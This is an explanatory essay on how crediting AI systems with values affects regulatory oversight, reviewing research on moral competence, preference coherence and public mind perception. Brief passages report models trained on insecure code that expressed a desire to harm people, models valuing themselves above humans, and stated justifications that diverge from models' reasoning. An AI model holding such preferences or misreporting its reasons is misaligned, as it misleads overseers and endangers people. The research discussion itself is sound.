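# How overattributing deliberate values to AI systems distorts public and regulatory oversight

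## What does it mean to credit an AI system with values?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as motives, feelings or understanding, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars, the weather and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats anthropomorphism as an act of interpretation by users, designers or institutions, whether or not the system has the trait. It matters for oversight, the work of checking AI systems and the companies behind them, because a customer or official who misreads a system may check the wrong thing.

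Values are an especially hard trait to ascribe. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to handle complaints about fees. A customer asks for a refund of an overdraft charge and receives a refusal on the grounds that paying would be unfair to other customers. She will probably tell her friends that the chatbot "said" so, and Freire and colleagues point out that even this verb can encourage people to imagine an intentional speaker. A developer and a deployer are behind the reply. The developer built the underlying model, and the deployer, here the bank, offers the system to others. The customer is the user.

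### Three readings of one refusal

Suppose the customer complains to a banking regulator. What the regulator should ask for depends on how the word "unfair" got into the reply.

When a bank's chatbot cites equal treatment in refusing a refund, it may only be following a pattern, either because training made such sentences likely or because the bank's instructions call for them. The instructions may, for example, tell it to decline every overdraft refund and mention equal treatment. In that case the regulator doesn't need a theory of machine minds, only ordinary paperwork: the instructions, the dates on which the bank changed them, the name of whoever approved them, the written refund policy and a log of replies. If the log shows that the chatbot sent the same sentence to a customer whom the bank had charged twice by mistake, the facts relevant to fairness played no part in the decision.

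Or the reply may come from a process that tracks facts relevant to fairness, such as whether the bank made an error or whether other customers with the same charge got their money back. "Tracks" means that the decision changes when those facts change, but not when irrelevant ones do. To check this, the regulator would want results from tests, which could send the chatbot pairs of complaints that differ in one relevant fact and pairs that differ only in the customer's name or spelling. She should also ask what data the chatbot can reach. The answer may settle the matter quickly, because a chatbot with no access to other customers' refunds cannot be comparing this customer's case with theirs.

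Language models can track things in this sense. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers interfered with that representation, the model's behaviour changed. The interference was informative because finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it.

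On the most demanding reading, the refusal expresses a deliberate value, a consideration that an agent represents, weighs and acts on as a reason. The chatbot would have to represent fair treatment, weigh it against the customer's hardship, and turn her down for the sake of fairness, though it would not have to feel anything. A regulator who took this possibility seriously would need evidence that concern for fairness caused the refusal. It could test whether the chatbot still refuses when the bank deletes the line about equal treatment, and whether it shows the same concern when fairness favours the customer and costs the bank money. These checks lead towards tests of moral competence, which means producing acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Whatever the results, the regulator would still write to the bank, since no AI system is a legal person that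 a court can hold liable.

The readings can overlap. A bank might instruct its chatbot to compare past refunds, and the chatbot might do that well. In refusing the refund, it would then be both following instructions and tracking facts relevant to fairness. But tracking those facts does not amount to caring about fairness, and the customer sees the same sentence whichever readings apply.

### Crediting too much and crediting too little

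Overattribution means crediting a system with a motive, mental state or ability that the evidence does not support. In *Stop Treating AI Models Like People* (2023), Luccioni and Marcus used the word for a habit they saw in a tweet by US senator Chris Murphy, which they read as assuming that chatbots can teach themselves. Underattribution is the opposite mistake, denying a system an ability that the evidence shows it has.

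An observer can credit an AI system with values it lacks and also underestimate its abilities, because values and abilities are separate matters. Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses a customer's request. It has no commitment to fairness, but it can read five years of account statements in seconds. The customer gives up because she thinks the chatbot holds a principle and will not change its answer. She also thinks it can only recite stock answers, so she does not consider that her account history might have shaped the reply. A regulator with the same two beliefs would question the bank about its chatbot's ethics and never test whether refusals fall more heavily on some customers than on others.

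People who avoid attributing human motives to AI can still underestimate its abilities. *AI and World Models* (2026) warns that people instinctively and wrongly assume chatbots have mental states like their own, then flatly denies that there is any intelligence inside a language model. Luccioni and Marcus ended their essay by suggesting that readers treat the models as "fun toys". By January 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI developer Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, described models carrying out long, multistep tasks with growing autonomy. Luccioni and Marcus's warning about motives may well still be right, but their estimate of the models' skill is out of date.

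People disagree about which attributions are errors. In *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Ali Hasan calls an attribution biased only when it departs from accuracy or from the evidence. Swearing at a dishwasher as if it were malicious is usually just metaphor. Hasan worries more about a hypothetical friend, Kareem, who denies that ChatGPT is conscious but assumes that something in it functions much like understanding. Hasan thinks even this assumption goes too far, partly because small changes in wording often produced very different answers from the models of 2024.

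Others think the sceptics are too hasty. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents (systems that use a language model to pursue goals) can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts of both. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the common habit of ascribing minds to language models as a rational response to the old problem that nobody can observe another mind directly. On this approach, the ascription stands unless there is good reason to withdraw it. These arguments count against dismissing every mental description of a chatbot as a mistake. They give much less support to the claim about the bank, since a system could have beliefs and desires of some kind and still have refused the refund because of a line in its instructions.

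### The intentional stance and the design stance

A customer who asks what a chatbot "wants" is not necessarily mistaken. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how a person might predict the moves of a chess computer. One method, the design stance, is to learn what the machine's builders designed it to do and predict that it will do it. This works unless the machine breaks down. Another, the intentional stance, is to treat the machine as an agent with information and goals and predict that it will make the most rational move. This method carries an extra risk because it assumes that the machine is well designed as well as working, so a weakness in the program will make the prediction wrong.

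Dennett accepted that risk for a practical reason. The best chess computers of the day were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. An opponent does better to treat the machine as a rational player, while an engineer who wants to rebuild it needs the design stance. One person can switch between the two without contradiction. The bank's customer is in the opponent's position. If she guesses that the chatbot is "trying to treat people alike" and pastes in proof that her neighbour got a refund, she may get one too. An engineer who has to change tomorrow's replies will learn more from the instructions and the training records, as will a regulator who needs to know who can change those replies.

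Each stance can be pushed too far. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. These attributed beliefs and desires correctly predict that the lectern will not move, but they were chosen to fit what everyone already knew. A thermostat is a more plausible case. People can say it believes the room is too cold, but it has no concept of heat or of a room, and the same mechanism attached to other equipment could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

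If saying that the chatbot "values fairness" predicts nothing beyond the refusal that prompted the description, it adds as little as saying that the lectern has beliefs. And if changing one line of the bank's instructions leads the same model to write that fairness *requires* the refund, the word "fairness" is about as loosely attached to the system as "heat" is to the thermostat.

Freire and colleagues present the intentional stance as a practical strategy whose success implies nothing about what the system really is. That fits Dennett's 1971 paper, but ten years later he argued that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, if a chatbot acted as a fair-minded agent would across thousands of varied cases, there would be a serious case for crediting it with valuing fairness. Language models may fall short on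 reliability, however. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) grants that the stance often helps with these models, but warns that a change of context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs and that models readily take the description of a situation as a cue to play a role. Their fluency makes this harder to notice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) contrasts the thermostat, for which the stance is a harmless shortcut, with language models, whose output is sophisticated enough that people keep attributing mental states to them well after this has stopped being a mere convenience.

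People can also take the design stance too far. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio faults those who treat a language model as completely predictable, or who dismiss its output as meaningless because there is no subject behind it. He considers "what is the model trying to do" a useful question and objects only to stopping there. Text that opens applications or runs code has effects whether or not anyone meant it. Designers do not control each output, but they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the system can act.

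### How a language model comes to have dispositions

A chatbot's dispositions build up in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each character knows and wants. By the end of pre-training, it can simulate many characters.

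The developer then post-trains the model, adjusting it so that its replies in conversation better match the developer's preferences. Marks and colleagues see this as refining one character, "the Assistant". They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's goals and values, as one would Linda's, but call it potentially "fraught" to attribute values to the language model itself.

Evidence from Marks and colleagues shows why reasoning about a character can be useful. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming tasks, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not show this broad change. A programmer who sabotages work unasked is probably a bad character, while one who writes flawed code on request is only following instructions,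 and the models' behaviour matched this difference. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is.

The last layer, added at the time of use, is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer writes and the customer usually does not see. According to the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare, researchers tend to agree that these prompts can have a meaningful effect on behaviour. In an example from Anthropic that resembles the bank's case, an airline tells its chatbot not to discuss the weather and gives no reason. Anthropic wants Claude to comply, as a new employee would, on the assumption that the airline has a legitimate business reason. A bank could likewise write "do not offer refunds" without explanation. The remark about fairness might then be the model's own addition, the kind of thing a polite bank employee would write, even though nobody at the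 bank had thought about fairness.

People make deliberate choices about the values an AI system is meant to have. Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and that the document directly shapes training. They add that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public guidance for its models around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, application developers give directions within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. The people who write such documents hold deliberate values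 in the full sense. Only tests of the model can show whether training then produces a deliberate value in it, a process that tracks the right facts, or only a habit of phrasing.

### Trust, blame and the target of rules

A mistaken attribution could distort oversight in three ways, one of which is through trust. A customer who thinks the chatbot refused on principle may accept the refusal and never complain, so the regulator never hears of the case. Hasan fears that people will think AI systems are more trustworthy than they are. Underattribution can also do damage, if the customer ignores the chatbot's accurate warning about fraud because she thinks it is too stupid to have noticed any.

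Crediting an AI system with values can also affect who gets blamed. If the chatbot "decided" that refunds are unfair, the chatbot looks responsible, and people overlook whoever wrote its instructions. Salvaggio, writing during the dispute over whether OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue", argues that attending only to a model's intentions shifts accountability from the machine's design to the machine itself, which he thinks suits the companies that control the design. His argument is about rhetoric and who benefits from it, and it leaves open whether jurors or officials really shift blame this way.

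Finally, Salvaggio expects the same habit of thought to produce rules that focus on the product and leave the company alone. A requirement that bank chatbots "hold fair values" would do nothing about a secret instruction to refuse every refund, whereas a duty to show the regulator that instruction would expose it. But the insecure-code experiments show that training can give a model dispositions nobody chose, so it is risky to regulate only what companies write down. If the bank's chatbot had picked up a tendency to refuse customers who write in broken English, no document at the bank would mention it, and the regulator would find it only by testing the chatbot.

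## Do AI systems reason morally or hold stable values?

A regulator who tests a bank's chatbot will probably get many acceptable answers. On their own, these show moral performance, which is the production of morally acceptable outputs, but not moral competence, which requires producing them for morally relevant reasons. A chatbot that refunds a customer whom the bank charged twice has performed well, but it has shown competence only if it gave the refund because of the double charge and not, for example, because the customer wrote more than three paragraphs.

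*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes giving good moral answers from having the competence to judge well. According to Freire and colleagues, the distinction draws on linguistics, where Noam Chomsky separated what a speaker knows of a language from how she uses it on a given occasion. When a person keeps judging well, observers usually attribute it to an underlying competence. That inference is shakier for a language model, because the model learned from an enormous stock of human moral writing and might produce a good answer just by following patterns in that writing. Many people already prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, but Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that talk of "moral expertise"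 presumes "a capacity that we don't have tests for".

Freire and colleagues also keep moral competence apart from moral agency, which involves acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for one's conduct.

### Three obstacles to measuring competence

Testers cannot easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral dilemma or imitating such reasoning, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Well-known dilemmas are little help because models have been trained on both the dilemmas and the commentary about them. The paper recommends unfamiliar questions that can expose a model that gives whatever answer the asker seems to want. One example involves artificial insemination that would make a father his own child's half-brother.

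Another obstacle is that many considerations interact in a moral judgement, and only some of them are relevant. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to vary both kinds of detail in each question. A competent system should change its answer when the lie protects a surprise party, but not when only the day changes.

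Moral pluralism causes two difficulties. According to Freire and colleagues, a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so one utilitarian answer does not show that the model has a utilitarian outlook. UAB Reporter stresses that moral standards vary between cultures, which makes it hard to agree on how to mark a model's answers. Haas and colleagues suggest the world may need an international effort to write culturally specific tests.

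Models are also sensitive to how a question is presented. In one case that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short free answers. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. But his point about missing tests also applies to claims that models lack moral competence, since the lack of a good test does not show that a capacity is absent.

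### Picking out the facts that matter

Most published moral dilemmas are written in a way that helps whoever answers them. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and brand names, uses words like "steal" and "lie", and ends with a question that makes clear a moral judgement is needed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how models perform without this help.

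The researchers began with 12 dilemmas from earlier research. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a group of lay people answered five questions about each dilemma: which features mattered morally, how much, why, what they concluded, and what else they would want to know. The researchers kept the best lay answer to each dilemma, and 590 online assessors compared answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five questions, and GPT-4o did better on four.

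For a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished scenarios, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as them. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions.

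The reversal was fairly small, although Kilov and colleagues call it striking. Their method gives each model a score β relative to the lay answers, and the chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Claude had the lowest score for identifying relevant features, −0.35, which corresponds to a chance of about 41%, where 50% would mean no preference. GPT-4o's score of 0.33 on the same question in the first experiment corresponds to 58%.

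The assessors may also be unreliable. Professional philosophers answered the new scenarios too, and assessors rated their answers no higher than lay people's on any question. Philosophers may have no advantage in such cases, or online assessors may not reward what philosophers are good at, in which case they may have misjudged the models as well. The new scenarios were also unpublished, so they could not have been in the models' training data. These two experiments don't show how much of the drop came from noise and how much from unfamiliarity.

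Irrelevant material can also directly change a model's moral verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing 60 pleasant, unpleasant and neutral short texts and images before moral questions. One text might describe a picnic, another a foul smell. After an unpleasant text, the small model Gemma 3 4B became 48 percentage points more likely to call other people's everyday behaviour wrong. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama 3.2 3B became 30 points less likely to choose the moral action. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in these two.

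Most of Llama's 30-point fall probably came from adding any text at all, rather than from the text's emotional content. Unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the moral choice by no more than 9 points in any model compared with a neutral text, such as one about getting ready for work. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model in the experiment, and may be smaller still in the best systems of late 2026.

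Irrelevant things influence people's behavior too. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from experiments in which pleasant smells made shoppers more helpful and lawnmower noise made people less helpful. If this sensitivity ruled out moral competence, few humans would be morally competent.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

An observer who doubts a model's verdict can ask for its reasons, which usually sound good. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. In one, the Heinz dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Other language models graded the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, whose six stages run from avoiding punishment to universal ethical principles.

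Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, against roughly 20% for human adults, and each model's answers stayed at much the same level across the dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that developers' training rewards the language of human rights and universal principles, whether or not there is any moral reasoning behind it. The scores alone are weak evidence for this. A language model doesn't develop through childhood, so there is no obvious reason to expect its answers to match the spread among human adults, and a moral philosopher would probably score high on all six dilemmas too.

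The comparison between the models' reasons and choices is more useful. Overall, the two matched fairly well, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). But some models regularly combined stage 5 or 6 arguments with actions that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in two large models with special training in reasoning. Assigning a stage to an action is debatable, though, because Kohlberg graded the argument, and two people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug.

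In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 hard dilemmas and, without using Kohlberg's scale, compared the reasoning before each verdict with the justification the model then gave the reader. A judge model labelled the main type of argument in each text. For each of the eight models with readable reasoning, the two labels differed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and for Llama 3.3 on 42%. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Someone who read only the justifications would therefore think the models were more concerned with outcomes than their reasoning suggests.

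Some of these mismatches may be labelling errors, since a single model did all the labelling. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers had only the companies' summaries of the models' reasoning. Earlier experiments that Henselmans and colleagues cite have shown that even full reasoning text can leave out what produced an answer.

The same researchers found evidence in the models' favour when they put critical questions to each model about its own argument and had two judge models score the replies. Seven of the nine models failed at least one criterion in fewer than 13% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 failed in about half, mostly because they hedged when challenged. Outright contradiction was rare. If a facsimile of moral reasoning should break down when someone questions its steps, these models mostly passed. Hedging may not be a fault, since it is reasonable for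 a bank employee, for example, to soften her position after a customer raises a fair objection.

### The reply from Zhu and Lazar

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) aims to examine how models arrive at moral decisions as well as which decisions they reach. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, human experts wrote a rubric listing what a good analysis should contain. Strong models' free-form analyses earned only about 60 to 75% of the marks, which looked like evidence that the models reason poorly about morality.

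In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the comparison in the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, which Lazar also worked on, was unfair. The humans had listed points that might matter, while the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves some points out. Zhu and Lazar instead had the models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. An automated judge then checked how much of each human rubric the model's rubric contained.

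| Model | Human rubric content captured by the model's own rubric | Score of the model's open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models' rubrics also contained points the humans had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They had picked dilemmas where the humans seemed to have the most points of their own, so the ratio might be higher elsewhere. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar admit that some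 people would not count these as moral considerations. Without that category, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. On consequences and harm, the humans had slightly more points of their own than the models did.

They also blame the human rubrics for some of the low scores. A single criterion might require that a solution be both "suitable and humane", or that an answer make a point in a particular way. The benchmark's instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 flagged criteria that broke this rule and proposed new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

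Scores were bound to rise somewhat, because broader criteria are easier to meet, and language models decided how broad to make them. The rewritten test also barely separates strong models from weak ones. The small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. The original scores are no easier to interpret. As Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody asked humans to write the free-form analyses, so a score of 60% might be better or worse than a person's.

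The rubric-writing result makes it hard to argue that models are ignorant of moral considerations. When asked for a list, even small models produce most of what a philosopher would, and Llama 3.2 3B captured 81% of the philosophers' points. But capturing a human rubric mainly tests coverage, so a long list can do well even if the model can't tell which points should decide the case. In experiments by Shaw and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B became 30 percentage points less likely to do the right thing in easy cases after it was given an irrelevant paragraph.

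Zhu and Lazar caution that a model could write good rubrics and still fail in messier settings, where it has to notice for itself what matters. They add that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

### From listing considerations to acting on them

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) had nine models act as agents facing a single decision in each scenario. One agent sees a chemical leak developing but has instructions to wait for legal review. Another can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. A third works for a financial company and can either answer a question about data policy or send a link, which the company prefers. The researchers treated both options in each case as defensible and tested only whether a model chose between them coherently.

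The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with identical relevant facts and at five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times. Stability measures whether rewording changes how often the model acts. Monotonicity measures whether that rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. Decisiveness is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels, where p is the rate of acting. It is 0 if the model acts half the time, 0.64 if it acts 90% of the time, and 1 if it always does the same thing. For the fourth measure, the researchers added facts that settled the dilemma, so that everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured one option, and scored how often the model took it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four measures, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

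No model did well throughout. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting differed by 99 percentage points between two wordings of the same facts, at one level of stakes in one scenario. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one such comparison.

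The models also responded to relevant facts. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. Only five of the 27 model-scenario pairs scored below 0.9 on monotonicity, so most models did not switch back and forth as the stakes rose.

On the data question, Claude nearly always disclosed the details. It kept disclosing them even after the legal team reported errors in the documents and the customer asked for the link, when its behaviour should have changed. Consistent disclosure might look like a principled commitment to openness, but a fixed habit would look the same until the facts changed.

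Libert and colleagues conclude that current agents may not be coherent enough for alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values or intentions, to apply to them. Three scripted yes-or-no decisions are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The largest gap between wordings is the most extreme of many comparisons, so it should not be read as typical. If both options are defensible, a split between them is not obviously a moral failing, although a customer could fairly complain if her outcome depended on it. The study also has no human comparison.

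### Are there stable preferences underneath?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about earlier models. They made 23 models choose which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated each question, with the pair in both orders, to get a probability for each choice.

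They then tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices. They gave each outcome x an average utility μx and a variance σx², which allows for noise. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ converts the scaled gap between the averages into a probability. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The preferences are more coherent when this formula fits the choices better.

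Larger models had more consistent preferences. For example, they formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples of options, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also report disturbing preferences, including cases where models valued themselves above humans.

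The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but much weaker evidence of values. A program that scored each outcome by how cheerful its wording was, and always chose the higher score, would never produce a cycle, even though it had no reasons for its ranking. The choices were also statements about imaginary outcomes, so they don't show what a model would do with a real decision.

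Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined another use of questionnaires, measuring how closely a model's answers match the values of a particular culture. They tested whether the match is a stable property of the model, whether agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found significant limitations in these surveys and warned that what looks like a model's cultural outlook may come from the design of the test. The same concern applies to political questionnaires given to models. Khan and colleagues did not test the rankings in *Utility Engineering*, so their result does not refute those rankings.

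The two findings are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order and framing of their questions. Suppose a bank's chatbot grants 70% of refund requests when a tester averages over ten wordings. It might grant about 70% under each wording, or every request under seven of them and none under the other three. In either case, the average would help someone forecast the bank's refund bill, but it would be little use to a customer who happened to pick one of the three wordings that are always refused.

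Libert and colleagues found large gaps between wordings when they tested 2026 models in agent scenarios, which shows that an average across wordings can hide large differences in a model's decisions. They did not measure preference rankings, though, so newer models could still have the coherent preferences that *Utility Engineering* reported, even if their decisions are unstable. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability, and their data fit both. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording obscures, in which case training it to ignore wording could help. Or it may have no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings, in which case safety would depend on restricting where and how people use the model.

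### What an observer can safely attribute

Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses a customer a refund and cites fairness. If she asks what a fair decision would take into account, the chatbot will probably give her a good list, and a regulator who assumed otherwise would be underestimating the system. But the refusal does not show that fairness was the reason for it.

The regulator can conclude more if she tests the chatbot as the bank runs it, with the bank's instructions in place. If refunds depend on whether the bank made an error, across many wordings of the request, she can say that the chatbot tracks those errors in refund decisions. She should not expect it to handle fraud reports as reliably, because success in one of Libert and colleagues' scenarios poorly predicted success in another. She would also need to repeat the tests whenever the bank changed the model or its instructions.

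## How much mind and morality do people see in AI systems?

Psychologists mostly study how people view chatbots by asking for ratings. The scales go back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page article in *Science* for which Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered all 78 possible pairs but used only one question, such as which character was more able to feel pain.

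Gray and colleagues used 2,399 completed surveys to work out which of 18 mental capacities had ratings that rose and fell together across characters. Eleven of them, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, formed a group they named experience. The other seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, formed agency. Participants saw a lot of agency in God, for example, but little experience. Psychologists use the term mind perception for how much agency and experience people see in something.

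People tended to say that the character with more agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), and that the character with more experience would be more painful to harm (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Researchers now often add two matching scales. An entity has moral agency if its own acts can be right or wrong, and moral patiency if others can wrong it. But the 2007 correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of them a machine, so they are weak evidence of how people judge machines.

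### From a robot vacuum cleaner to a self-driving car

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human, on all four scales. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered two questions per scale with a number from 0 to 100.

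For agency, participants rated how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. The experience questions were about pain and pleasure. For moral agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

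| Scale | Lowest-rated entity | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4 | Jennie (robot puppy), 22 | Cicero (plays the board game Diplomacy), 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Plate, 4 | Roomba (vacuum cleaner), 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9 | Roomba, 23 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 12 | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | 95 |

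Participants rated every AI system as having more agency than the inanimate objects but less than an ant. They also rated an ant above a chicken, so placing AI systems below an ant was less dismissive than it sounds. Cicero's rating did not differ significantly from that of a chicken or a human toddler.

The ratings of experience were much lower. ChatGPT's rating did not differ significantly from those of a rock and a hard drive, and even the lifelike Jennie was rated far below an ant. On average, these Americans did not think ChatGPT feels anything, which counts against the idea that the public generally credits chatbots with feelings.

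Average ratings can be low even if a minority of people believe that AI is sentient. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey by Anthis and colleagues in which 10% of people believed that ChatGPT is sentient and 20% believed that at least some existing AI is. If nine people in ten rate a chatbot's feelings at 0 and the tenth rates them at 50, the average is 5, the same as the Roomba's. Such beliefs can matter a great deal even if few people hold them. Ladak and colleagues also mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after growing close to a chatbot that he thought was sentient and turned to for moral advice.

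### Moral ratings that outrun ratings of mind

Participants attributed more morality than mind to AI systems. On moral agency, the Tesla did not differ significantly from a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. Replika, a companion chatbot, and Wysa, a mental health chatbot, scored higher than every animal except the chimpanzee. All 14 systems scored far below a corporation, so participants did not see any of them as more answerable for harm than a company.

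Mind perception explains only a little of this. For the AI systems, the model that Ladak and colleagues fitted to the ratings was:

moral agency = 31.5 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

Perceived agency and experience together accounted for 11% of the variation in the moral agency ratings. Cicero was rated about 18 points higher than Jennie in agency, the widest gap between any two of the 14 systems, but in this model that gap corresponds to a difference of only about 5 points in moral agency. The systems' actual moral agency ratings spanned 31 points. In the model, a system with no perceived mind would still get a moral agency rating of about 32. Cicero had the highest agency rating, but its moral agency rating was higher than only those of the Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero.

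Ladak and colleagues suggest that the stakes explain the difference. A car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can do serious psychological damage, whereas a Diplomacy program only plays a board game. That seems plausible, but it raises a doubt about what the questions measure. A participant who says it would be very wrong for a self-driving car to harm a person may only mean that the harm would be very bad, or may be thinking of Tesla the company. Ladak and colleagues concede that two questions cannot fully separate the machine from the people behind it, although an extra analysis led them to think this is unlikely to explain their results. The Tesla's high score is therefore weak evidence that people see cars as moral agents, and better evidence that they will apply moral language to a machine without first deciding that it has a mind.

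### Good advice from something without a mind

People may value a chatbot's moral advice even if they don't think it has much of a mind. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short answers explaining why an action, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, is or is not wrong. A philosophy student had written one answer in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. Participants did not know this, and only seven guessed that a machine had written any of the answers.

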